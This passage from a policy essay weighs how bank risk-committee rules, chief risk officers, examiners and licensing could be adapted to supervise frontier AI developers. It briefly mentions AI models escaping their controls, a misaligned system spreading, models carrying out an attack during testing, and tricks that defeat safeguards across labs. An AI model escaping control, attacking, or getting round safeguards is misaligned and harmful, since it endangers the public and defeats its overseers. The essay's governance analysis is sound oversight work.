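One remedy is to send warnings to somebody the founder does not control. Thomas would have each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies that could report directly to the board of an industry regulator. Michael Roseman had no such channel at MF Global. A founder could still dismiss an officer, but could not withdraw a warning the regulator had already received. Officers who approve safety tests might also need a licence from the regulator, which they could take to another employer.

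A warning does not stop a founder, however. That takes somebody with the power to refuse permission.

### What the bank record supports

The last premise is false as stated, or at least unproven. The studies of compulsory risk committees found no general fall in risk, and Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank both got into trouble with the structure in place. The structure could still be useful by making rare disasters less likely.

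A more defensible claim is that risk officers gain power when ignoring them has legal consequences. A former trader writes in *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk* that banks gave risk teams more say over trading desks after 2008, and credits capital requirements and British rules that made senior managers personally accountable. This is only one person's account, but it fits Wells Fargo, whose risk unit gained real authority only under the growth cap. If it is right, a law that required AI developers to have risk committees but left out the sanctions would copy the part of the bank model with less evidence behind it.

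### The bank rule rewritten

In Regulation YY, 12 CFR 252.33 covers risk committees and CROs at groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The table adapts the section's main clauses, taken from the eCFR, for an AI developer.

| Bank rule | Version for an AI developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to groups with at least $100 billion in assets | Applies to companies with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations | Needs a new threshold |
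| Committee approves risk policies and oversees the risk framework worldwide | Same, covering training, internal use and release | Yes |
| Board approves a written charter | Same | Yes |
| Committee deals only with risk | Same | Yes |
| Committee meets at least quarterly and records its decisions | Same, and also before major training runs and releases | Yes, with an addition |
| Chair is independent of management | Chair is also independent of any controlling owner | Yes, with an addition |
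| One member has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm | One member has managed risk at a comparable organization | No settled counterpart |
| CRO reports directly to the committee and the chief executive | Same | Yes |
| CRO reports to the committee at least quarterly | Same, and immediately after a serious incident | Yes, with an addition |
| CRO's pay is consistent with an objective view of risk | Same | Yes, but harder to satisfy |
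| CRO oversees company-wide risk limits | CRO oversees limits on conduct and, if possible, on risk | Only partly |
| Committee's duties include liquidity risk | Committee's duties include losing control of a model | No direct counterpart |

The threshold comes from Thomas, who concedes that computing power measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. He would let the supervisor change it, because established developers would want to set it to their own advantage. A rule about boards has to apply to companies, not particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour that approach for frontier AI law in general.

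The Federal Reserve could insist on experience at large financial firms because many people had it. Few people have managed risk at a frontier AI developer, and most of them have worked for the companies a similar rule would cover. The Dodd-Frank Act's broader phrase, "large, complex firms", would admit someone who had overseen safety at an airline or a nuclear operator. That person would probably recognize a badly run investigation but might not know whether a test of a model proved anything.

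The clause on pay would cause trouble because technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares. A CRO who held many shares would lose money by delaying an important release, so the company might have to pay its CRO mostly in cash.

The liquidity clause guards against a crisis that overwhelms a company within days, a danger AI developers also face. Its focus on cash seems unnecessary for them, since a developer that runs out of cash mainly hurts its investors, but a bank's contingency funding plan could be adapted into a plan for shutting down a model that has escaped its controls. Mehta proposes something similar, based on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how regulators could wind them up. Managers at AI developers could also have to approve a new model before their own staff use it, just as bank managers must approve new products.

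The bank rules on meetings, records and reporting lines are the easiest to apply to AI developers, while those that would help a director decide whether to object are difficult to apply.

### The powers behind the rule

Bank regulators can do a good deal to a bank whose directors ignore its CRO. Their main tools have only rough equivalents for AI.

| Tool | How it works for banks | Nearest equivalent for AI |
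|---|---|---|
| Licence | A bank needs permission to operate | Permission to train or release frontier models, as some propose |
| Deposit insurance | The insurer has money at stake and can end the coverage | None |
| Capital requirements | Shareholders have more to lose | Mehta's "buffers" of extra testing, audits and restrictions |
| Examiners | Officials read internal papers and question staff | Government evaluators inside developers, under the draft SAFE AI Act |
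| Growth cap | The cost rises until the bank fixes its problems | A limit on computing power or on the pace of releases |

AI developers do not need deposit insurance, which causes part of the problem at banks. Capital is more useful, but changing the owners' minds in the example of the $100 billion developer would take an implausible amount. Mehta's buffers would make a developer spend more on safety when its model seemed riskier, though the buffers depend on the same uncertain scores.

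Regulators need both examiners and sanctions, because neither is much use alone. Examiners knew that Silicon Valley Bank was over its interest-rate risk limit and did too little about it. A government with sanctions but no examiners might hear about a dangerous model from its victims, just as OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own models had carried out the attack.

If an AI supervisor could have only one of these tools, a licence would be the best choice, because the supervisor could make access for examiners a condition of it. Without that condition, examiners would depend on the company's goodwill. But revoking a licence is so drastic that a supervisor might never do it, and companies would know this. A limit on new training runs would be a more believable threat, especially if it lasted until the company had fixed its risk function.

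Licensing also has critics. Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that a simple version of drug approval would be poorly suited to frontier AI. Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack, which happened during testing, though a licence to train models would cover that stage.

Prevention matters more for AI than for banking in one respect. A central bank can lend to solvent banks during a panic, but Mehta notes that no comparable remedy exists once a misaligned AI system has spread.

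### Designs for an AI supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills makes the most direct proposal for bank-style supervision. He proposes a law that would bar companies from training models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke the company's licence. Wills argues that supervision suits a field in which nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write.

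The essay on continuous supervision adds that officials should watch a developer all the time, because the worst dangers may arise while the developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. Officials would first examine the company's risk management, then investigate anything that looked wrong, for example by trying to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. A risk committee's papers would be a natural place to start.

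Supervisors who work closely with a company may come to share its views, and some will hope for a job there. The essay quotes Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job at one they supervised. Supervisors can also examine the same problem at several companies, which makes unusual leniency towards one of them easier to notice.

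Thomas would give most of the work to a private body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American securities dealers and regulates them under a government agency's oversight. Membership would be compulsory, and the body's examiners would check everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. It could pay high salaries, and the president could not dismiss its board. Google has proposed such a body, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan.

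The obvious objection is that companies would be writing their own rules. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board (FINRA's has 12 independent members and 10 from the industry) and let the government agency impose a rule if the body failed to write an adequate one. Those checks depend on the agency wanting strict rules, so the design reduces political control but still needs a capable government supervisor.

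Mehta is more concerned with dangers that no single company can see. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards might also work on its rivals' models, just as Silicon Valley Bank's collapse helped set off runs at other banks. A company's risk committee would know only about the trick's use against its own models. Under Mehta's plan, developers would report such findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to specialist groups with response plans ready. Safety requirements would also tighten when capabilities were rising quickly across the industry, as some bank capital requirements do during a credit boom.

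Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and admits that the two Commerce Department bodies he has in mind have no authority to demand incident reports. He also warns that a government could use the clearing house to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the information and an expiry date, so that the system would end unless legislators renewed it.

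### False comfort and useful records

Mehta considers the objection that borrowing the language of bank regulation would give AI governance "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank rules work. He replies that his scores are meant to be tested and corrected, and that he is borrowing the bank rules' purpose rather than their form. That is a fair defence of a pilot project, but it is less convincing once a company can tell the public that its score is within the limit.

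The White House accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a committee could meet on time with no audit to discuss. The company could still truthfully announce that independent directors had reviewed its compliance.

Paperwork is another drawback, as the chairs of bank risk committees found. At an AI developer, preparing papers for directors may take time from the few specialists who test models.

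Opinions of the accord differ. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls its self-regulation a positive step in many ways. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups told senators in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Formal structures do the most harm when they lead legislators to think stronger measures are unnecessary, so it matters whether Congress treats the accord as a first step or as a substitute for those measures.

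The structure could be useful even if the committee's judgment can't be trusted, because it helps show later who knew about a problem and who was responsible. At Silicon Valley Bank, the judge could find that committees had known about the breaches partly because the bank had formal limits and reports. Wells Fargo's former risk officers had to answer for their own conduct because they had held defined jobs. By contrast, the public still does not know whether anybody told OpenAI's safety committee about the problems that came before the July attack. A rule like 252.33 would require somebody to report serious weaknesses to the committee, and would require the committee to record its response.

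Such records would restrain executives mainly if the executives expected an outsider to read them. Bank examiners can demand a committee's minutes at any time, but the White House accord does not create a regulator with that right.
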